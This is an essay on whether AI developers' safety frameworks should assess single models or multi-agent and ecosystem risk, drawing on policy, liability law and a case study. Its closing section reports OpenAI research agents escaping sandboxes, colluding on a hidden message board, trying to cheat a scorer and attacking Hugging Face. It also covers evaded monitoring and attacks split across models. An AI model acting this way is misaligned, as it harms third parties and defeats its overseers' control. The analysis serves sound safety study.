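# The case for the single model as the unit a developer can govern

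## What a developer's safety framework assesses and what critics say it leaves out

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing severe risks from its AI and deciding what safeguards those risks require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the research non-profit METR, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and finds that all three cover much the same dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that replicates itself without human control, and AI that automates AI research.

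Most safety frameworks assess one model at a time. Critics object that some of the worst outcomes could come from many models, agents and companies acting together, and that a developer who assesses each model separately will not foresee them. Defenders answer that a developer can govern only its own models, and that the wider danger is either impossible to measure or someone else's responsibility.

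### One model's path through a framework

Suppose a company named Tarn has just trained a model, Tarn-4. Strictly, a model is the trained network, a very large file of numbers called weights, without the tools and software around it. Tarn's framework includes a threat model for cyberattacks, which describes who might use Tarn's AI to do harm, what harm they might do, and the steps they would take. Tarn used this threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if it would let someone with ordinary programming skills break into a well-defended network.

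Tarn's staff now test whether Tarn-4 has reached that level. They build practice networks and connect the model to a harness, the software that runs a model on a task and manages its tools and memory. To give it the best chance of succeeding, they switch off its refusals, give it good tools and allow it many attempts. METR reports that frameworks generally share this aim of drawing out a model's full capabilities, and they schedule such tests during training and before and after deployment. Tarn could learn little from a half-hearted test about what a patient attacker might get out of the model.

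If Tarn-4 breaks into most of the practice networks, it has crossed the threshold, and Tarn must protect the weights and make the model safer to offer to customers. The weights need protection because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without Tarn's controls. To make the model safer for customers to use, Tarn trains it to refuse certain requests, filters what users send and monitors accounts for signs of an attack. Tarn then pays people to try to get around these measures.

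That leaves the release decision, which is the developer's choice of whether, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available outside the company. Tarn may write up its reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Tarn may release Tarn-4 to everyone, to a few security firms or to nobody. It may also use the model in its own work, before or without releasing it, which is called internal deployment.

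### Four things Tarn could assess

Every step so far concerned Tarn-4, so Tarn-4 is the unit of assessment, the thing whose risk Tarn judges. Tarn could have chosen a larger unit.

Tarn could have chosen to assess the AI system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and access to data. Tarn sells hospitals a maintenance assistant that reads their code and repairs faults. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how such agents work in a loop: plan, act, observe the result, repeat. The model does the planning, and the harness turns its output into actions. The same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. A filter may stop Tarn-4 from writing attack code,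 while a password to the patient records lets it do things it could not do in the practice networks.

When the company is the unit, the assessment covers the combined effect of all Tarn's activities: ten thousand copies of the assistant running at once, older models still on sale, and an unreleased successor that writes code for Tarn's engineers.

The ecosystem includes everyone else. A hospital's Tarn assistant exchanges messages with suppliers' and insurers' agents, which run on rival developers' models. An attacker can use Tarn-4 alongside a model that another company has released for anyone to download.

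These larger units carry two distinct but overlapping kinds of risk. Multi-agent risk arises from agents interacting, whoever runs them, so it can occur entirely inside Tarn, among its own copies. Ecosystem risk depends on the combined models and conduct of many developers, deployers and users. It can arise without agents interacting. For example, if a thousand hospitals rely on Tarn-4 and the model has one bad flaw, they may all fail at once. Many writers call ecosystem risk "system-level" risk, which is confusing because they mean the whole network rather than an AI system as just defined.

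### The wording agreed at Seoul

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed safety frameworks before governments secured a general promise from developers to do so. The practice spread with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories, and the government had added more organisations by February 2025.

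*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, applies to a "model or system", a phrase that recurs at each important step. The companies agree to assess risk before "deploying that model or system" and to set "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" become intolerable. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below those thresholds, they will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

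The promises are all worded in the singular, so a company can keep each one by considering its products one at a time. None expressly requires it to find out how a product behaves among other companies' agents. Wider social effects appear only in a pledge to prioritise research on "societal risks". Risk assessments should consider the context in which products are "developed and deployed", and a company may define its thresholds by deployment context or "other relevant risk factors" as well as by capability. A developer could therefore count the presence of other agents as part of the context. But it must also be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, which favours thresholds based on what a laboratory can test.

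Governments adopted similar language. At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, which the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) describes in terms of when "model capabilities" could pose severe risks. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published frameworks and puts capability thresholds first among their common elements.

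### The neglect critique

The neglect critique is that frameworks which assess single models miss multi-agent and ecosystem risk. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make this critique in the most detail in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They write that developers build and test today's AI systems "in isolation", although those systems will soon interact. They limit their list to risks that emerge only among several agents, or that become much harder or different in kind when there are several.

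They sort the failures by the agents' objectives and by what people want from the agents. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but fail to reach it. Two driverless cars can block an ambulance if one was trained to pull over to the right and the other to the left, even though either rule is sound on its own. Two Tarn assistants in one hospital could repair the same fault in incompatible ways.

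Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any case where agents with different but partly overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for someone without leaving anyone else worse off. Their most everyday example is a personal assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The assistant does what its user wanted, but once everybody has one, nobody can book dinner. Booking systems and many other social arrangements work partly because people are slow and have limited patience, and Hammond and colleagues expect agents to remove those limits. They also consider more serious cases, such as military escalation.

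Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. Pricing agents may learn that high prices are profitable as long as no one undercuts them, even if no developer intended this. Collusion can also defeat several methods for keeping advanced AI safe that rely on one AI to check another.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating, but more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse.

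Behind these failures they place seven risk factors:

- Information asymmetries: agents hold private information, and may bluff or misjudge one another because of it.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in the links between them, can alter the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and competition may favour agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops.
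- Commitment and trust: agents may be unable to make promises that others believe, or may make threats that they cannot take back.
- Emergent agency: a group can have abilities or goals that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: a network of agents gives attackers new ways in.

Emergent agency bears most directly on Tarn's threshold. An attacker can split a break-in into steps, give the difficult but innocent-looking ones to Tarn-4, and give the plainly malicious ones to a weaker model without safeguards. Each model may have passed its own assessment. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which this kind of division worked.

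Hammond and colleagues call an AI system aligned when it acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Aligning each model would not prevent all conflict between agents, because their principals can want different things.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, extend the objection from tests to safeguards. They call prompts, training and content filters "pointwise" because these govern how one instance of a model responds to one input. When models exchange messages, one model's output becomes another's input, and a small deviation can grow with each exchange. For example, one agent may take an instruction buried in another's message as a command and repeat it to a third. By then, a filter at any single point no longer isolates the fault.

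Bisconti and colleagues define emergent systemic risk as a collective property that nobody can observe in single-model evaluations, that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and that reduces safety, reliability or accountability in the system as a whole. If severe risks of this kind exist, Tarn's procedure cannot find them, however good its testers are. This follows from the first condition of the definition, which does not establish how many such risks exist or how severe they are. Bisconti and colleagues describe their taxonomy as conceptual and preliminary, with experiments still to come.

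Other researchers make the same criticism. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, examine scenarios in electricity grids and social welfare, starting from the principle that good behaviour in the parts does not always produce good behaviour in the whole. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 sets of safety tests for agents in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, and write that multi-agent dynamics "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". However, that sentence is part of their definition of the category, and their experiments covered other kinds of risk, so the paper supports the critique without adding new evidence.

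### The defence in four premises

Someone who accepts much of this can still deny that Tarn's framework should change. The case for the single model rests on four premises.

1. Control. A developer controls its own models and the software it builds around them. It does not control rivals' models or customers' conduct: Tarn can retrain Tarn-4, but it cannot retrain the model inside the insurer's agent. The premise has to establish that the sources of wider risk lie mostly beyond the developer's reach. It also needs a principle that is easy to overlook, namely that a company need assess only what it controls. Reid and colleagues offer some support for the factual half. They find that an organisation's "unilateral reach" covers a setting where it governs every agent, and gives out as its agents move into shared platforms and then onto the open internet. They write about organisations that deploy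 agents, though, and a defender would have to show that the same holds for developers.

2. Release. The release decision is the natural place to intervene, because until then the developer can still change the model or withhold it. For this to support the conclusion, little severe harm can arise earlier, in training or internal deployment, and the developer must have much less power afterwards. What Tarn knows about Tarn-4 on the day must also be enough for a sound decision, without a forecast of the other agents it will meet.

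3. Measurement. Testers can measure what one model is able to do, whereas nobody can measure the risk of an ecosystem well enough to base a decision on it. Hammond and colleagues concede part of this: researchers are still working out how multi-agent harms would come about, and commercial secrecy could keep developers from testing their agents together. Defenders can add that Tarn should answer only for marginal risk, the risk one model or developer adds to what would exist without it. The premise must show more than that wider tests are difficult. They have to be too poor to guide any decision, while tests of single models are good enough by the same standard. And it has to be right to keep out of a framework whatever nobody can yet measure.

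4. Division of labour. Risk that arises among many companies belongs to regulators, who can bind all of them. Here too the critics provide material. Hammond and colleagues see many multi-agent risks as collective action problems, in which all would gain from restraint and each does better by leaving it to the rest, and they expect private actors on their own to do too little. The premise needs regulators with the powers, the knowledge and the speed for the task. They must also be able to do it without assessments that only developers could supply.

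The control premise could be enough to make the case if a company needs to assess only what it controls. Anyone who doubts that principle has to rely on the other premises. The control, release and measurement premises together would show that a developer is badly placed to deal with ecosystem risk, but that could be true even if nobody dealt with it. The division-of-labour premise is meant to fill that gap.

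The premises can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that frameworks should at least assess each model. It requires only that a model's abilities contribute to whatever harm follows and that its developer can test them. The critics do not dispute it, and Bisconti and colleagues call existing safeguards "necessary but insufficient".

The strong conclusion is that frameworks need not assess anything wider than the single model. Taken literally, this would excuse Tarn even from testing the hospital assistant, which the Seoul wording already covers, so "single model" is more fairly read as one model with the tools and safeguards its developer supplies. Even on that reading, the conclusion has to hold for every kind of wider risk: the ten thousand copies that Tarn runs itself, the insurer's agent, and the attacker with two models. Tarn could take a position between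 the two conclusions by testing its assistants as a group, or Tarn-4 alongside a rival's model, while still declining to answer for the whole ecosystem. A defender of the strong conclusion has to show that Tarn need not run even those tests.

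## What a developer controls and what follows for its responsibility

The control premise starts from the philosophical principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. According to the argument, Tarn can control only its own models, so its duties end there, and its safety framework should too.

There is also a practical reason to limit a developer's responsibility to its model. If Tarn promised to prevent every harm that its customers and rivals might cause, it would soon break the promise, and nobody could tell which failures were its fault. Tarn can keep a promise that covers only Tarn-4, and outsiders can hold Tarn to it.

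### The developer's levers

How much a developer can control a model depends partly on where the model runs. Tarn's customers send requests to its servers and never hold the weights. Some developers publish their weights instead, so anyone can download and run the model. A developer has seven main ways to limit harm, and publishing the weights weakens or removes nearly all of them.

The first thing Tarn controls is the training data. It can leave out texts on virology, as some developers of biological models have done, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Publishing the model does not restore the missing knowledge, though a determined user can train the model on the omitted material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, tested how well filtering withstands such training. The filtered model resisted training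 on up to 25,000 papers about biological threats, a result that Christ Church, Oxford, describes as more than ten times better than earlier methods. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* calls filtering a useful first step but not a complete defence. A filtered model can also still read a virology paper that a user gives it.

The refusals a model learns in behavioural training remain in the published weights, but they are fragile. *Deep Ignorance* reports that existing methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining.

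Input and output classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that screen requests and answers. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on biological risk from published weights, cites them in arguing that developers can at least partly manage the misuse of models whose weights they keep private. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of a model can leave the classifiers out.

Tarn decides who may use the model, and for what, by controlling account access. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes reserving sensitive answers for verified users, because the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Tarn can also monitor what an account does over weeks, which reveals more than any single request. Tarn can do neither when people run the model on their own machines, though a company that hosts copies for others could still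 do both.

Usage terms still formally apply after a model is published. Tarn can attach a licence that forbids cyberattacks, but it has no records that would show if someone broke it.

Finally, a developer can withdraw a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model for long-running tasks after limited internal use exposed failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI built new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot fully withdraw it, because it can delete only its own copy.

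*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on data, learning and the surrounding system, because each fails in its own way when used alone. A developer that publishes its model loses most of these controls, and data filtering is the most robust of those that remain.

The premise that a developer's ability ends at its own models therefore both understates and overstates that ability. While Tarn hosts Tarn-4, five of the seven levers act on how people use the model, so Tarn can also influence what its customers do. Once Tarn publishes the weights, it can no longer fully control even its own model. Because Tarn chooses to publish them, its loss of control is a poor reason to say it has no duty.

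### Two ideas from accident law

US law has long dealt with harm that several parties could have prevented. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gives the example of a steam train whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. If the cheapest remedy is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, perhaps the farmer should bear most of the cost of fires. If a guard on the chimney would be cheaper, the railway should pay.

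The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies this reasoning, an economic form of the control premise, to a securities firm that uses a general-purpose AI model. The firm knows securities law and may have a dedicated compliance team, so it can probably prevent violations more cheaply than the model's developer.

But the same reasoning can also support holding the developer responsible. If Tarn-4 has a flaw that affects a thousand hospitals, Tarn can repair it once, while each hospital would have to find its own workaround. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries arising from their AI, regardless of fault. One of his reasons is that they can avoid such harm more cheaply than anyone else who would be deterred by the threat of liability, since consumers respond poorly to it.

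Calabresi's test also requires a comparison. Tarn cannot know that the insurer is the cheaper avoider without asking how the harm would arise and what each party could do about it, and answering those questions means assessing more than the model.

The component-parts doctrine fits the control premise more closely. It generally protects the supplier of a sound part from liability for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it. Its standard statement is section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of US law that many courts follow.

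The accident behind the Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) shows what the doctrine covers. Davis worked at a Sharp factory in Memphis that made microwave ovens. His production line had six Komatsu presses, each with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when interrupted. The layout, drawn by another supplier to Sharp's specifications, put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain off. In 1996 Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

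Davis sued Komatsu, although his own expert made clear that his criticism was of the line, not the press as a separate product. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. The federal appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the state recognised the doctrine, and the Tennessee court adopted section 5.

Under section 5, a component seller is liable if:

- the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm; or
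- the seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The official commentary explains that it would be unjust and inefficient to make sellers scrutinise products they had no role in developing. The sellers would need enough expertise to review the decisions of a business that is already responsible for the finished product.

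Suppose a start-up buys access to Tarn-4 and builds a tool that recommends drug doses. If the tool is dangerous only because the start-up left out a check on the patient's weight, Tarn can compare itself to Komatsu. Tarn loses that protection if it helped redesign the tool around its model, or customised the model specifically to work as part of the tool. Giving general technical advice or building a component to the customer's specifications would not be enough to make it liable.

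In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered how this exception might apply to AI. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and she sued Google as the maker of a component. The judge said that alleging the app used technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing infrastructure. The judge let the claim against Google proceed.

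At that stage the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case. The ruling shows that a supplier of models or computing power may have to defend itself against claims that it participated in someone else's product, but it did not establish that Google had done so.

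The analogy with presses is weak in one respect. Courts worried that component makers would have to hire experts to review machines their customers understood better, but an AI supplier often has expertise that its customer lacks. A hospital that builds a tool on Tarn-4 may know a great deal about medicine and very little about how the model responds to a hidden instruction in a message. Tarn cannot inspect every customer's product, but it can test the common kinds and warn about what it finds. Warnings matter under section 5 because inadequate instructions or warnings alone can make a product defective, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes in its summary of product liability law.

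### Is safety a property of the model?

The component-parts doctrine assumes that someone can judge whether a part is sound before it goes into a product. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that this usually isn't possible for AI, because safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, and an attacker can withhold that information.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or file. An attacker might ask Tarn-4 to write an email telling an accountant that a deadline is close and that she must open the attached document. The email's text is ordinary, and the danger is in the attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model. Tarn could be sure of preventing such emails only by making the model refuse to write all emails, including honest marketing. Narayanan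 and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be placed where attacks arrive. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

This is good evidence that developers cannot prevent all misuse by changing their models. But it also implies that testing Tarn-4 in isolation usually cannot establish whether it is safe, which poses a difficulty for a framework that considers only the model.

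Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief that safety is a model property survives because it is convenient. If it were true, a company could decide before release whether its model was safe enough, and accountability would be fairly clear, since the company would be liable only when the model's safety guarantees failed. A defender of the single model wants this clarity, but Narayanan and Kapoor say the real allocation of responsibility is messy. They propose that anyone who hosts a model, whether or not its weights are public, should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also say that developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from beneficial ones.

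Their claim mainly concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. Even within misuse, they make exceptions for memorised copyrighted text and for material that is objectionable however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a larger concession in a footnote to the essay. They had first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the image has consented. They add, however, that refusing all nude images is a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, while refusing all emails is hard to justify. So a developer can sensibly put a safeguard in the model even when the model lacks context, if the safeguard blocks little of value.

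Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied that May in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He accepts that many safeguards belong in the wider system or the setting where people use it, but he objects to blanket statements that exclude either level, because finding the best point for an intervention takes careful judgement. By "model property" he means that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask whether anyone can assess safety from the model alone, and a developer could agree with them about assessment while agreeing with O'Keefe about interventions.

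Later work supports each side on a different point. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to be certain not to assist a bioterrorist. The filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance* do not offer certainty, but they suggest that a developer can remove much dangerous knowledge without barring the model from bioengineering altogether. This favours O'Keefe's view of where safeguards can work.

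*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) supports the other side with a distinction from safety engineering. Reliability can be a property of a single component, so engineers can examine it in a model, but safety is a property of the larger system. An unreliable model may do no harm if people design the system to catch its errors, and a perfectly reliable model may be useful to a malicious user.

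The phishing argument is weakest when the danger comes from the model's own conduct. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on an attacker who hides the purpose of a request, but there is no such attacker when an AI pursues its own harmful plan. Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Systems of Concern* that agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning are dangerous in themselves, and more so in highly capable systems. If they are right, a developer can learn something important about a model's safety before knowing who the customers will be.

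Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since made the original essay part of a broader case against worst-case predictions about AI, in their book *AI Snake Oil* and later essays, which Jotwell reviews together. O'Keefe, who takes the other side, co-wrote a 2025 working paper on "law-following AI", which would build obedience to the law into AI systems themselves.

Tarn's framework can usefully distinguish ability from safety. Tarn can find out whether Tarn-4 can break into its practice networks, but whether that ability makes a release unsafe depends on who can use the model and how well the targets can defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to build realistic attack tools around models, so that defenders get early warning of what adversaries will soon be able to do. They would have outsiders do this, because a developer that finds a danger it cannot fix must admit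 to releasing the model anyway.

### The earlier dispute over models and uses

Today's critics treat the single model as too small a unit, but a few years ago many people in the industry thought it was too much to ask developers to assess general-purpose models at all.

The European Union's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, with the strictest duties for uses such as hiring and policing. While the Act was being negotiated in 2022, OpenAI lobbied against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. In a submission that *Time* magazine published in 2023, OpenAI said that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. On that view, most of the burden would fall on the businesses that used the model in those ways.

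Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that the creator of a model can't guarantee that it will be used harmlessly, any more than the maker of a web browser or a calculator can (quoted in Willison, 2024). He concluded that governments should regulate high-risk applications, and that holding the creators of general-purpose tools liable would leave only big companies able to build them.

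California's SB 1047 took the opposite approach in 2024. Its central duty, as quoted in a Lawfare essay, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The duty also covered derivatives of the model, and the word "enabling" extended it to harm that someone else carried out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

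In that dispute the model was the more demanding unit, because the alternative would have left developers with few duties for general-purpose models. People who now defend assessing single models may therefore be defending a hard-won obligation rather than an excuse to do less. The history also raises a problem for the control premise, which uses developers' lack of control over users to argue that their duties should stop at the model. Howard used the same fact to argue against duties at the level of the model, and it cannot justify both limits.

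### From "does not control" to "has no duty"

Lack of control does not by itself cancel a duty. Tarn does not control attackers, but it tests whether Tarn-4 helps them, and its framework contains a threat model that describes them in detail. Tarn has already accepted responsibility for foreseeing what strangers might do with its model and for making the harm less likely.

Tarn-4 is the instrument of the harm both when the attacker uses it and when the insurer's agent passes on a malicious instruction that the hospital's Tarn assistant obeys. A defender who wants to treat the two cases differently therefore needs a better reason than that the insurer's agent runs on a rival's model. That difference would justify excusing Tarn only from harms in which its models play no part, and few critics would hold Tarn responsible for those.

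"Ought implies can" means that a developer has no duty to prevent a harm it cannot prevent, but it may still have a duty to investigate that harm if it has the means. An engineer who designs a bridge has to estimate the wind and the lorry traffic, despite controlling neither. A safety framework is largely a plan for finding out about risk, so Tarn's inability to retrain a rival's model does not rule out a responsibility to test its assistant alongside that model.

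Tarn also has influence over much that it does not fully control. It can require a hospital by contract to keep a person in charge of changes to patient records. It can set the assistant to ignore instructions from outside agents by default, and many customers never change a default. It can also use its logs to see what other agents are sending to its assistants across hundreds of hospitals, a pattern that no single hospital could see.

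*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a model's supplier may also update it outside the deployer's direct control, so the system may change after the deployer has certified it. A hospital could test its assistant thoroughly on Monday and be running a different model on Tuesday. Tarn controls those updates and the hospital does not, so a principle that ties duty to control supports holding Tarn responsible for them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies that principle to the whole stack, from computing power to records of conduct, so that whoever controls a layer can bear liability for failures in it. Recording a customer as the owner of the finished system does not, by itself, make the customer responsible for layers it cannot control.

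Tarn's influence is limited, because a hospital can ignore the contract, refuse to share its logs to protect patient privacy, or move to a supplier that asks for less. It would be unfair to judge Tarn as though it had full control, but negligence law sets a more moderate standard of reasonable care. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* explains that the injured person need not have had any prior relationship with the defendant. Courts disagree about how far this duty covers harm that a third party inflicts, so the law does not automatically support the critics.

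Tarn also cannot defend itself simply by showing that other developers assess one model at a time. Failure to follow an industry's safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, according to another essay in Lawfare, but following its customs is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of duty, partly because a radio cost little compared with what it could save. By that reasoning, the cost of a wider test and the harm it might prevent matter more than whether rivals run it.

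Rane (2026) argues that whether anyone can foresee harmful AI behaviour depends largely on the diligence of the AI's creators, who currently have little incentive to look. If a developer such as Tarn were responsible only for the dangers it had already discovered, it would gain by testing less. A duty to investigate such dangers would remove that advantage.

The component-parts doctrine still gives the defender a reasonable limit. Tarn need not inspect every product that customers build on its model, or guarantee the conduct of agents that other companies run. But the doctrine excuses the maker of a part on the understanding that someone else is responsible for the whole. Komatsu could leave the safety of the press line to Sharp because Sharp was responsible for the entire line. When a hospital's assistant deals with a supplier's agent and an insurer's agent, no company has designed the combination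 or is responsible for all of it.

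## When one developer runs many models and agents

Tarn runs every copy of its hospital assistant on its own servers, along with its other models. It decides how many copies to start, when to switch them off, what they can share and which records to keep. If a company should assess what it controls, Tarn should assess all the copies and models together, so that premise supports assessing a wider unit than the single model.

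A defender could accept this and still think it makes little practical difference. If Tarn has tested Tarn-4 thoroughly, perhaps ten thousand copies of it will do nothing unexpected. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in its own research environment attacked another company, and the records they left are the best evidence so far on this point.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the agents were looking for a way to cheat on them.

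Outsiders saw many of the same records. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training.

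The attack involved two OpenAI models. One was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist with difficult tasks and collaborate with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it, and only a few staff used it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, but in the attack it ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

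Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Each had its own sandbox, a closed computing environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet and isolated from the other agents. About 1,200 of them nevertheless found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. By the end of 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

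Most of the agents had been given tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such exercises among ExploitGym's 898, and found that they made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. The agents wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They believed it would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how it worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents were trying to deceive a check that did not exist, because OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts.

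The agents soon organised themselves. One with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work to hundreds of others, which often passed part of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had at some point received assignments that traced back to this coordinator.

Early on 11 July one agent made a breakthrough in an attack on Hugging Face, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Many of the agents stopped running early the next day, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

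### What OpenAI was monitoring

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the test.

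OpenAI used security tools to detect suspicious activity on its research network, and other systems to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work. But the monitoring of reasoning had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on training and testing. The agents also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products. OpenAI had switched some of these off to measure what the models could do without them.

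There were several warnings before July's attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Others found the note and began to leave their own.
- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the resulting message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
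- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had knocked out a shared internal service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed its tests two days later. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

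In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Staff elsewhere in the company had known about the board for weeks. Assessing either model would not necessarily have brought these reports together, because they concerned different training runs and tests and had gone to different people.

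### What tests of each model could have revealed

Much of the danger was still visible in the internal model alone. ExploitGym was measuring the model's ability to break into systems, and OpenAI's review of the training records after the attack showed a growing willingness to do so without permission. The model had become more likely to probe the computers around it during a training run.

OpenAI had sometimes rewarded this behaviour by accident. In one exercise, it told an agent to set a particular time on a post on a practice social media site, but the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time that way. It earned a reward, and rewards make a model more likely to repeat what it did.

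Even the habit of contacting other agents had already appeared in training. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official tool, and some learned to improvise other channels when that tool was off. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that OpenAI did not intend the agents to share, rose sharply. A developer that had looked for this pattern before July would have had good reason to restrict the model, though OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight made the pattern easier to find.

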